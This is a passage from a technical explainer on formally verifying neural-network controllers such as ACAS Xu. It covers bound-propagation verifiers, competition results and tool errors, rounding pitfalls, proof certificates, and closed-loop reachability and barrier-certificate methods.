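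Comparing neuron coverage to code coverage is still popular. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) argues that covering more statements makes tests more likely to find a problem in a program, and that neuron activity should likewise show whether the inputs have passed through all possible cases. But these are cases of the network's arithmetic, which weakens the comparison. *TensorFuzz* (2018) had already warned that ordinary coverage methods do not transfer easily to networks.

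These experiments do not rule out every use of coverage. They measured how well image classifiers resist altered pictures, and a controller with five numbers as input may behave differently. Aviation also uses coverage to find code that the tests, and perhaps the requirements, do not account for. Neuron coverage can sometimes do the same for a network. Suppose training had added a third node to the small network, so that the network computed ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 5·ReLU(x − 100). Tests with x = 3 and x = −3 would pass and leave the third node at zero. Seeing coverage of only two thirds, the engineer would look for an input that activates that node, and any input above 100 would expose the fault.

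This is much harder to act on in a network of realistic size. An engineer who finds an untested branch in the cruise control can read its condition and decide whether to add a test, add a requirement or remove the branch. The condition for a neuron deep in ACAS Xu is that a weighted sum of 50 other neurons is positive, and the engineer cannot tell from that what situation it represents. Low neuron coverage therefore reasonably suggests that a test suite is too small, but high coverage is weak evidence that it is adequate. Kim and colleagues proposed dropping the comparison with branches and scoring each test by how much it differs from the training data, which at least relates the tests to something the engineers chose.

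### Looking for the links after training

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. They look for circuits, small groups of components that produce a particular behaviour. If a circuit were responsible for advising "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away, an engineer could link the requirement to that circuit as if it were a block.

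The usual way to test a proposed circuit is to hold the rest of the network at fixed values and check, on sample inputs, that the output hardly changes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that circuits chosen this way can stop matching the network after even infinitesimal changes to the input. They replace the samples with a proof. For every input z within a small distance of some chosen examples, the circuit C has to match the full network G to within a tolerance δ:

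‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

To check this, they connect the network and a copy of the circuit to the same inputs and treat the two as one larger network. α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that the outputs never differ by more than δ. The search starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, restoring it if the proof fails. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, one pass would take 300 proofs, and repeating the passes until no single neuron can be removed could take tens of thousands. Hadad and colleagues tested the method on image networks and obtained circuits with much stronger guarantees than sampling gives.

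A proved circuit is still a different thing from a designer's link, because a network can contain several circuits for the same behaviour. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. The network combines six components with XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

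The output always equals x₂. The component v₁ can produce this alone, and v₂ and v₄ can produce it together, since x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂. These two circuits share no components, and neither has an unnecessary one. The network has five such minimal circuits in all. Two engineers could therefore link the same requirement to different parts of the network, and both would have a valid proof. In the cruise control's mode chart, the requirement about the brake links to only one arrow, because somebody drew that arrow to meet it.

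The proof also covers only small regions around the chosen examples, whereas φ₂ applies to every distant, slow intruder. Within those regions, the proof shows that the circuit agrees with the network, even where the network is wrong. One of the circuits in the network that fails φ₂ may therefore reproduce the failure.

An engineer who can run α,β-CROWN on the network and a copy of its circuit can also run it on the network alone, which is a smaller problem, to check directly whether the requirement's formula holds. The check does not require anyone to understand the weights. Circuits may still be useful if the formula does not hold, since they could narrow down which neurons are involved and help the engineer decide how to retrain.

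## Proving what a neural network outputs for a range of inputs

The property φ₂ covers every distant, slow intruder. That is an infinite set of inputs, so no number of simulations can prove it. A network verifier works on the whole set at once. For a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, it tries to prove that

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

or to find a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. For φ₂, X contains every situation in which the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the ownship flies at 1,145 or more. Y contains every list of five scores in which "clear of conflict" is not the least likely choice.

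The proof needs no induction, because an ACAS Xu network stores nothing between steps, but general-purpose tools handle the arithmetic badly. Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) call it infeasible to prove such a property in a proof assistant, because networks are huge and have no meaningful parts to reason about separately. Researchers have therefore written verifiers specifically for neural networks, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) counts more than a dozen.

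### Bounds from intervals and from straight lines

Here is a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU nodes:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Only one node can be positive at a time, so y is the distance between the two inputs and never exceeds 1. Suppose a verifier has to prove that y never exceeds 1.

The method that takes the least computation propagates intervals through the layers. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so each ReLU output lies in [0, 1] and their sum lies in [0, 2]. This bound is sound but too loose to prove y ≤ 1. The method treats the two nodes as independent, although both depend on the same difference, so it allows both to equal 1 at once.

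CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps that relationship by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. If a node's weighted sum z can range from l (negative) to u (positive), then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

In the example, write d for x₁ − x₂, so that l = −1 and u = 1. The upper lines are

ReLU(d) ≤ (1 + d)/2 and ReLU(−d) ≤ (1 − d)/2.

CROWN adds them, which cancels d and gives y ≤ 1. In a deeper network, CROWN works backward from the output, substituting such lines layer by layer until it has a linear expression in the inputs, whose largest value is easy to compute.

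Lines are not always enough. The small network from earlier, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), returns its input. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a verifier has to bound how far the output can exceed the input. The true answer is 0. Replacing the two nodes with their lines gives

output − x ≤ (1 + x)/2 + αx − x = 1/2 + (α − 1/2)x

With α = 0 or α = 1, this can reach 1. With α = 1/2, it is 1/2 for every x, which is the lowest bound these lines can give. A variant, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by following a gradient, much as training searches for good weights. To lower the bound to 0, a verifier has to consider positive and negative x separately.

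| Method | Proved bound on output − input |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 |
| Lines with α = 0 | 1 |
| Lines with the best α | 0.5 |
| Two cases, x ≥ 0 and x < 0 | 0 |

### Splitting into cases

In branch and bound, the verifier first computes bounds for the whole problem. If they are too loose, it splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It keeps splitting until it has proved every part or found a counterexample in one of them.

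The verifier can split on the sign of a node. In the first example, if x₁ ≥ x₂, the second node is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first node is 0 and the same argument applies. Plain intervals are now enough to prove y ≤ 1. The verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting both ranges at 0.5 gives four squares, and intervals give y ≤ 1 in each of them. Splitting inputs suits ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, but is impractical for an image with thousands of pixels, so verifiers of image networks usually split on nodes.

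Once the verifier has fixed the sign of every node, the network is a linear function, and a linear program finds its exact maximum. Splitting on nodes can therefore settle any such question about a ReLU network, given enough time. β-CROWN uses the conditions from each split to calculate the bounds. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* states that β-CROWN is complete for ReLU networks, whereas CROWN and α-CROWN alone are not. The tool α,β-CROWN combines all three.

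Splitting into cases can take a very long time. A node is undecided if its bounds allow both signs. With n undecided nodes there can be 2ⁿ combinations of signs, and they can all occur. For example, if a network has n inputs between −1 and 1 and one node ReLU(xᵢ) for each, every combination occurs for some input. Good bounds reduce the number of cases because they show that many nodes have only one possible sign, and they let the verifier close a case before it has split on all the remaining nodes.

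No verifier is likely to be fast on every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test networks that each encode a 3-SAT logic puzzle. Each network has an input that violates its property exactly when its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all such networks would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known method can do.

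How hard a proof is also depends on how the network computes its function, so an engineer may get a proof for one network but not for another that behaves identically. The tool Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it has more undecided nodes but gives the same outputs. On a benchmark of original and rewritten networks, PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, solved 94 of 120 problems, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them.

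Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, builds on SMT solving. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear inequalities, by treating the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables. These variables may temporarily violate the ReLU function. Reluplex repairs the violations one by one and splits into cases only when the repairs keep failing. The original runs on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, PyRAT proved φ₁ for each of the 45 networks in one to three seconds. Some of the speedup comes from faster hardware, but the newer tools also compute much tighter bounds, for thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

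### What the ACAS Xu properties require

MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* checks all ten properties with the company's own verifier. The first four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 separate problems. These seven properties show the range:

| Property | Situation | What the network must do | Proved / refuted / open |
|---|---|---|---|
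| φ₁ | Intruder distant and much slower | Keep the score for "clear of conflict" above −1,500 | 45 / 0 / 0 |
| φ₂ | Same as φ₁ | Not rank "clear of conflict" last | 4 / 39 / 2 |
| φ₃ | Intruder 1,500–1,800 ft ahead, flying towards the ownship | Not advise "clear of conflict" | 42 / 3 / 0 |
| φ₄ | Intruder 1,500–1,800 ft ahead, flying away but more slowly than the ownship | Not advise "clear of conflict" | 42 / 3 / 0 |
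| φ₅ | Intruder 250–400 ft away, approaching from the left | Advise strong right | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| φ₇ | Large vertical separation | Advise no strong turn | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| φ₈ | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | Advise "clear of conflict" or weak left | 0 / 1 / 0 |

The verifier also proved φ₆, φ₉ and φ₁₀, so in total it proved 137 of the 186, refuted 47 and left two open.

MathWorks' verifier can only check whether a network gives the same answer throughout a box of inputs, so the example rewrites each property in that form by adding layers. For φ₃, the extra layers compare the score for "clear of conflict" with the highest of the other four scores. These layers need no new type of node, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). The verifier starts with the whole region as one box. It computes the advice at the centre and tries to prove with CROWN that the rest of the box gets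 the same advice. If that fails, it searches the box for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the box and repeats. The limit is normally 150 rounds, but φ₇ needed a higher one. The search for counterexamples involves chance, so the totals can change from run to run.

MathWorks runs α,β-CROWN only on φ₆, which the tool proves, and refers readers to the competition for the other results. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 139 of the 186 problems and refuted the other 47. The two instances of φ₂ that MathWorks' own verifier left open must therefore be true.

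The counterexample to φ₂ described earlier, with an intruder 55,950 feet away, was a real violation only if the highest score marks the preferred advisory. In the benchmark example it does, because MathWorks multiplies the last layer by −1. "Clear of conflict" had the lowest score, so it was the network's last choice, and the network would order a turn to avoid a slow aircraft more than ten miles away. The turn would be a nuisance to other traffic but probably would not cause a collision. The proof also does not show where the fault came from. The original lookup table may have the same fault, in which case the network learned it correctly.

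The six refutations of φ₃ and φ₄ may be due more to the properties than to the networks. All six occur on the same three networks, which the system uses when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and τ, the time until loss of vertical separation, has one of its three largest values. An intruder straight ahead is no threat if it is far above or below and will stay there for some time, so "clear of conflict" could well be the right advice. Neither property takes vertical separation into account, so retraining these networks until φ₃ held could make them worse. Katz and colleagues at first checked the first four properties on only some of the networks, but later extended them to all 45, as the competition does.

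### Local robustness is a weaker kind of property

Many published proofs about networks concern local robustness. For a chosen input x and a small distance ε, it requires that

every input within ε of x gets the same answer as x.

MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* describes two aircraft that will collide unless one of them turns. When they are 15,000 feet apart, with the ownship flying at 954.6 feet per second and the intruder at 1,050, the network advises a weak right turn. The example examines how far off these speeds can be without changing that advice.

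- With errors up to 3 percent, CROWN proves that the advice stays the same.
- With errors up to 8 percent, CROWN returns "unproven", because its bounds for weak right overlap those for strong right and "clear of conflict". Cutting the intruder's range of speeds in half settles it, and CROWN proves both halves. So does α-CROWN, without any cutting.
- With errors up to 25 percent, even α-CROWN returns "unproven". A search then finds a counterexample on its eighth attempt: with the ownship at 1,169 feet per second and the intruder at 802, the network advises "clear of conflict".

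The user sees "unproven" at both 8 percent and 25 percent, although the property is true in only one of these cases. Design Verifier's "undecided" result has the same problem.

The counterexample at 25 percent is not a fault either. MathWorks points out that the advice makes sense, because a slower intruder no longer threatens the ownship. A network that always advised "clear of conflict" would be perfectly robust but would never prevent a collision. A good controller has to change its advice for some inputs, and it cannot be robust close to where the advice changes.

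Somebody chose the region and the acceptable answers for each of the properties φ₁ to φ₁₀ by thinking about aircraft. In a local robustness check, by contrast, the region is a small neighbourhood of an example, and the acceptable answer is usually the example's label or the network's own output. Researchers use such checks mostly for images, where nobody can write the behavioural property as a formula. The algorithm handles both kinds of check in much the same way, and MathWorks even classes φ₅, φ₆, φ₉ and φ₁₀ as robustness requirements, since each allows only one answer throughout its region.

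### What verifiers can handle now

Since 2020, the annual competition VNN-COMP has run network verifiers on the same instances and comparable hardware. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. α,β-CROWN won that year and again in 2026, when 13 tools took part. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, proving the property in 1,982 and refuting it in 1,182.

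The networks ranged from about 100 weights and biases to 138 million. Ladner and colleagues give results for each benchmark, and size turns out to be a poor guide to difficulty:

| Benchmark | Weights and biases | Instances | α,β-CROWN: proved / refuted / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small drone controller | 275 | 80 | 68 / 12 / 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 / 47 / 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 / 0 / 77 |
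| Traffic signs, with weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 / 36 / 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 / 33 / 40 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 / 0 / 0 |

The largest network had a perfect score, while one of the smaller ones had the most open cases. Some of the VGGNet-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most of the nodes decided. The vision transformers use operations such as softmax, which are harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties.

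α,β-CROWN's 94 percent is not a reliable estimate of its chance of settling a new property. Nearly a third of the instances come from one benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers. α,β-CROWN solved all of those instances, and without them its share falls to 91 percent. The teams that enter tools also vote on which benchmarks belong in the main track, and they may tune their tools for each benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, although it removed easy instances from several of them. For small controllers with a handful of inputs, though, the record is very good. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within a time limit of about two minutes per instance.

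SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, shows how much of this depends on splitting. It searches for a counterexample, then runs CROWN and α-CROWN once on the whole problem, and stops if they fail. On ACAS Xu it proved only 54 of the 139 true properties. The other 85 needed branch and bound or something equivalent.

Vibecheck, the tool in second place, solved 3,108 instances. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the competition recorded no wrong answers for it. Writing a fast verifier has evidently become much easier, which makes it more important to know how a verifier's errors would be detected.

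### Wrong answers

The 2026 competition penalised eight of the 13 tools for at least one incorrect result. The counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs:

| Tool | Incorrect results |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Most of these errors may pose no safety risk. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. Anyone can catch such an error by running the network on the supposed counterexample. A false proof is more dangerous because it gives no specific input to test.

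Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the competition's organisers reject a proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. The counts of incorrect answers are therefore a minimum. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT claimed proofs of all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. But the people who built this benchmark had removed nearly all the instances for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. ACT solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and gave three incorrect answers on ACAS Xu, which makes it doubtful that it has a much better method for transformers.

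SobolBox shows even more clearly that good results don't make a tool sound. It samples a network's outputs, searches for the extreme values and reports that a property holds if the extremes it found are acceptable. Its developer says that such answers are unsound. On ACAS Xu, it reported 115 properties as true and received no penalties, although it had proved none of them.

Two benchmarks try to test soundness directly. One uses networks that encode logic puzzles with known answers, 50 of each kind. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every instance in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably meant a bug. In 2026, NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect results on SoundnessBench, and α,β-CROWN, whose team wrote the benchmark, made its only error of the year on it. Like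 any tests, these benchmarks can show that a verifier is unsound but cannot prove that it is sound.

### Rounding

Even a verifier without bugs can prove something false about the program in the vehicle. Most of the algorithms treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but the vehicle's processor rounds its results. The verifier usually rounds in its own calculations too.

Someone can design a network to magnify the effect. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because numbers of that size are stored in steps of 8. Suppose a node adds 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000. Adding them in that order gives 0, but adding the two large values first gives 1. Later layers can use this node as a switch, so that the network behaves well on one machine and badly on another.

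In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues built networks on this principle that a theoretically complete verifier wrongly certified as robust. Some tools have since added protection. PyRAT, for instance, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. But Szász and colleagues argued in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output and still miss what the deployed program computes, because that depends on the precision and order of the program's operations. They built networks that detect such features of the machine running them, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

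Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a switch of this kind. The realistic danger for a project that trains its own network is a score very close to a limit, which has also caused trouble in the competition. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample if it violated the property to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be right under the rules. Since 2026, the input must meet the property's conditions exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the result does not count against a tool that claimed a proof.

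Verifiers still contradict each other. On the 50 instances of an adaptive cruise control benchmark in the secondary track, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and refuted 16, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each refuted 17. At least one instance must therefore have both a proof and a counterexample, yet the competition penalised no tool. The most likely explanation is a counterexample that counted only because of the tolerance. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that in such borderline cases, any definition of a valid counterexample depends on the software that runs the network.

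### Certificates that another program can check

One reply to unsound verifiers is to stop trusting them. Instead of only reporting that a property holds, the verifier also writes out its proof as a certificate, and a separate program checks it. For the network that computes the distance between x₁ and x₂, a certificate that y ≤ 1 could look like this:

| Case | What y equals | Inequalities to add | Result |
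|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0 | y ≤ 1 |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₂ − x₁ | x₂ ≤ 1 and −x₁ ≤ 0 | y ≤ 1 |

The checker has to confirm that the cases cover every input, that each formula for y follows from the network's weights, and that the inequalities add up. It does not have to choose the cases or find the inequalities, which takes most of the verifier's complicated code. The checker can therefore be a much smaller program, and it can calculate in exact fractions to keep rounding errors out of the proof. It would hardly matter whether a person or an AI system wrote the verifier, because a bug in the verifier could stop it from finding a proof but could not make a correct checker accept a false one.

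A certificate can be very large because it needs an entry for every case that the verifier closed, and branch and bound can produce enormous numbers of cases. Researchers have worked on producing and checking such proofs since at least 2022, but VNN-COMP does not yet require them. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

A certificate of this kind still applies only to the network with exact arithmetic. To cover the compiled program as well, an engineer can prove a slightly stronger property than the requirement. For φ₅, the engineer could prove that strong right beats every other advisory by some margin, and then show that rounding in the generated code can never change the difference between two scores by that much. The second step depends on the processor and the order of the additions, so the engineer would have to repeat it if either changed.

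## Proving that the network and the vehicle together stay safe

Proving that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching does not rule out a collision. Every output could satisfy this property while the network alternated between advising weak left and weak right turns each second, and the ownship would then weave slightly and keep flying towards the intruder.

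Properties like φ₁ to φ₁₀ concern a single run of the network. Whether two aircraft collide depends on many runs and on how the aircraft move between runs, so a safety proof has to cover the closed loop.

### Following a set of states around the loop

Reachability analysis computes which states a system can get into. For a controller that runs in steps, it works like this:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible starting state.
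2. Compute a set that contains every command the controller could give in those states. For a network, this means bounding its outputs.
3. Use the plant's equations to compute a set that contains every state those commands could lead to.
4. Check whether the new set overlaps the unsafe states. If it doesn't, go back to step 2 with the new set.

If no set overlaps the unsafe states, no run of that length can become unsafe. If a set does overlap them, the system may be able to reach an unsafe state, or the overlap may contain only unreachable states added by the over-approximation.

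Those impossible states can take over very quickly. Take a plant whose state x changes by whatever the controller commands, and a controller that commands half of x in the opposite direction:

x′ = x + u, with u = −0.5x

If x starts in [−1, 1], its true range halves at every step, since x′ = 0.5x. Interval analysis bounds u by [−0.5, 0.5], then adds the ranges of x and u to get [−1.5, 1.5] for x′. It does not track that u is negative whenever x is positive, so it allows x = 1 and u = 0.5 together.

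| Step | True range | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±57.7 |

The controller works perfectly, but after ten steps the analysis can't rule out a state of 57. Intervals can also be too loose when the network is analyzed alone, but then the overestimate enters only once. In a closed loop, each step starts from the overestimated set produced by the previous step.

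### Keeping the link between state and command

A zonotope avoids this by writing every quantity in terms of shared variables. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, define it as the set of all points

c + Gβ, where each entry of β lies between −1 and 1.

Here c is the centre and G is a table of numbers. In the example, x = β₁ and u = −0.5β₁. Adding them gives x′ = 0.5β₁, which is exact because both terms contain the same β₁.

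A network's command is not an exact multiple of the state, so the tool encloses it between two parallel lines and gives the gap its own variable. If u = −0.5β₁ + 0.1β₂, then x′ = 0.5β₁ + 0.1β₂, which lies in ±0.6. If every step adds a new error of 0.1, the range shrinks from ±1 to ±0.6, ±0.4 and ±0.3 and approaches ±0.2. The analysis is no longer exact, but the errors stay bounded because the loop halves the old errors at each step, whereas they would grow if the tool used intervals.

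Zonotopes have flat sides, so they fit curves badly. For x between −1 and 1, the points (x, x²) form a curve, but an ordinary zonotope has to include the whole rectangle around it. A polynomial zonotope allows powers and products of the variables, so it can represent the curve exactly, as (β, β²).

A Taylor model similarly describes each state as a polynomial in the starting values plus a small interval for the error. On the same range, the best straight line through the origin differs from sin(x) by up to about 0.04, while the polynomial x − x³/6 differs by less than 0.009. The smaller error matters for vehicles because their equations contain many sines and cosines.

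When even these sets are too loose, a tool can split the starting set into boxes, as network verifiers do, but the number of boxes grows very quickly with the number of state variables.

### What the tools can prove

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, has had a category for closed loops with neural network controllers since 2019. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach both use Taylor models for the plant, but for the network JuliaReach uses zonotopes and CROWN-Reach uses CROWN's linear bounds. The fourth tool, immrax, uses intervals or sets with flat sides.

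| Benchmark | States | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | Three tools proved it, one refuted it |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3 | 10 s | Depends on the starting descent rate and the pilot |
| Cart with a rotating arm | 4 | 5 or 20 s | Three tools proved all versions |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 s | Three tools proved it |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 6 s | Four tools proved it for one controller, two for the other |
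| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | Two tools proved it for one controller, three refuted it for the other |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s | One tool proved it, for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool settled it |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Four tools proved it |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | Three tools proved it |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Two tools proved it |
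| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Three tools refuted it |

The immrax result for attitude control is unclear, because the report's table lists a refutation and its text describes a proof.

These are real proofs about moving vehicles, but they cover very little. In the cruise control benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly brakes, and the tools prove that the gap stays above a safe distance. The proof covers five seconds and assumes that the following car starts at a speed between 30 and 30.2 and the lead car at a speed between 32 and 32.2. To cover every pair of speeds on a motorway, an engineer would have to repeat the analysis thousands of times.

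The most impressive result is for a quadrotor that has to climb to a set altitude and stay there. Its starting position and velocity can vary, but it always starts level and without rotating. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the quadrotor always succeeds. CROWN-Reach had to divide the set of starting states into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach proved it only for a starting set a hundred times narrower in each of the six dimensions that vary.

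The cart-pole has only four states but was much harder to verify. Its controller runs every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds has to follow 500 control steps, each of which adds some error. CORA's proof covers 40 percent of the original range in each dimension, which is under 3 percent of the volume. In the docking benchmark, the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Simulations looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew too large to be useful.

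Sasaki and colleagues report that none of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Verifiers have handled networks with millions of weights on their own, so the repeated passes through the control loop are probably a bigger obstacle than network size.

Training can make a controller easier to verify. The navigation benchmark has two controllers with the same layout, one trained in the usual way and one trained on whole sets of states so that small differences in the input matter less. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Someone who wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training. But labels such as "more robust" can mislead. In the double pendulum benchmark, the tools showed that the "more robust" controller violates its limits and proved that the "less robust" one stays within its own, although the two sets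 of limits differ.

The tools made little progress in the past year. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered five tools on the same 12 benchmarks. One of them, NNV, did not return in 2026, and the other four settled essentially the same problems as before. The main change was speed. JuliaReach took 14 minutes on the double pendulum, down from 40, after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries.

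### ACAS Xu in the closed loop

The horizontal version of ACAS Xu is harder than any of these benchmarks. It switches among 45 networks, an encounter can last more than two minutes, and the starting states include almost every speed and direction. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that it prevents collisions throughout its operating range. They made the problem easier with some favourable assumptions:

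- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory exactly and immediately.
- The sensors are perfect.

They also changed the controller slightly by rounding positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so the analysis can run it on each one instead of computing bounds.

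The analysis works backwards from all the collision states, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and within 500 feet of each other. It divides these states into small cells and, for each cell and each advisory, computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It keeps only the states in which the network would have given that advisory, and repeats. If no states are left, that collision cannot happen. If the path leads back to where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart and the system is not yet active, the analysis has found a way to collide.

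With coarse rounding there were about 1.3 million cells, and the search found collisions within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship, which turns as soon as it can but too late. In a more worrying case, the intruder is behind the ownship, which is already moving out of the way, and the system orders a turn that takes it back into the intruder's path. In a third, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction, and this jump may well have caused the switch.

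They did prove that the version with rounding never collides when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, although the proof checks for collisions only once a second. It took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. The proof does not apply to the original networks, and the original system can collide at 964 feet per second.

An engineer could install the version with rounding instead, since it is the one with the proof. Bak and Tran point out that this version behaves like a large lookup table, which is what the networks were meant to replace, although it still uses far less memory than the original table.

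An earlier study proved that a simpler system related to ACAS Xu was safe. Its method can account for sensor error and slow pilot responses, but the proof assumed fixed speeds for both aircraft and took 227 processor-hours.

### How much simulation would have found

Julian and colleagues had evaluated their networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size under their own assumptions. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes, most batches contained none. Across the 150 million of those runs, the ownship never collided at more than 343 feet per second, so even this much simulation would not have revealed the collision at 964 feet per second.

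The number of collisions depends heavily on whether the intruder flies straight. In Sheikhi and Bak's broadest benchmark, which varies the starting positions, headings and both speeds, a million simulations with a straight-flying intruder produced about 8 collisions. When the intruder kept turning at one of the four advisory rates, the count was about 410 to 600. Sheikhi and Bak note that no system could be safe against a faster intruder that deliberately steers towards the ownship. In 2023, they judged a full proof infeasible even for straight flight.

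All nine simulated encounters in MathWorks' R2026a example passed the 500-foot test, but this doesn't prove that any other encounter is safe. At the collision rate Bak and Tran measured, nine random encounters would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a collision, so a system known to be unsafe would almost certainly have passed too. MathWorks chose its nine to represent different situations, which is better than choosing at random. But two of them are tail chases, like Bak and Tran's second collision, and both passed.

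According to the example, its requirements are realistic illustrations, and a system with safety criteria to meet would need many more. But an engineer who copies this workflow will see the same "verified" status for these simulations as for a requirement that a tool has proved for every input.

### Certificates that cover all time

Reachability analysis stops after a fixed number of steps. A barrier certificate can show that a system stays safe forever. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state, and Kranzlmüller and colleagues give three conditions for it:

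- B is positive in every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative in every starting state.
- Wherever B is exactly zero, the system's motion makes B decrease.

The system starts where B is at most zero, and B would have to rise above zero for the system to become unsafe. The third condition makes that impossible. For a system that moves in steps, the third condition becomes "if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0".

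In the small example, suppose x starts in [−1, 1] and is unsafe beyond ±2. Then B(x) = x² − 1 works because it is positive in the unsafe states and at most zero in the starting states, and it stays at most zero after each step from a state where x² ≤ 1, since x′ = 0.5x gives B(x′) = 0.25x² − 1.

This is a proof by induction, and B(x) ≤ 0 is the stronger property that makes the induction work. Design Verifier's k-induction also has a counterpart here, where the condition only has to hold if B has been at or below zero for several steps.

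A Lyapunov function V shows that a system settles at a target state x\*, for example a drone hovering in place. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state the conditions for a system that moves in steps:

V(x\*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for some κ > 0

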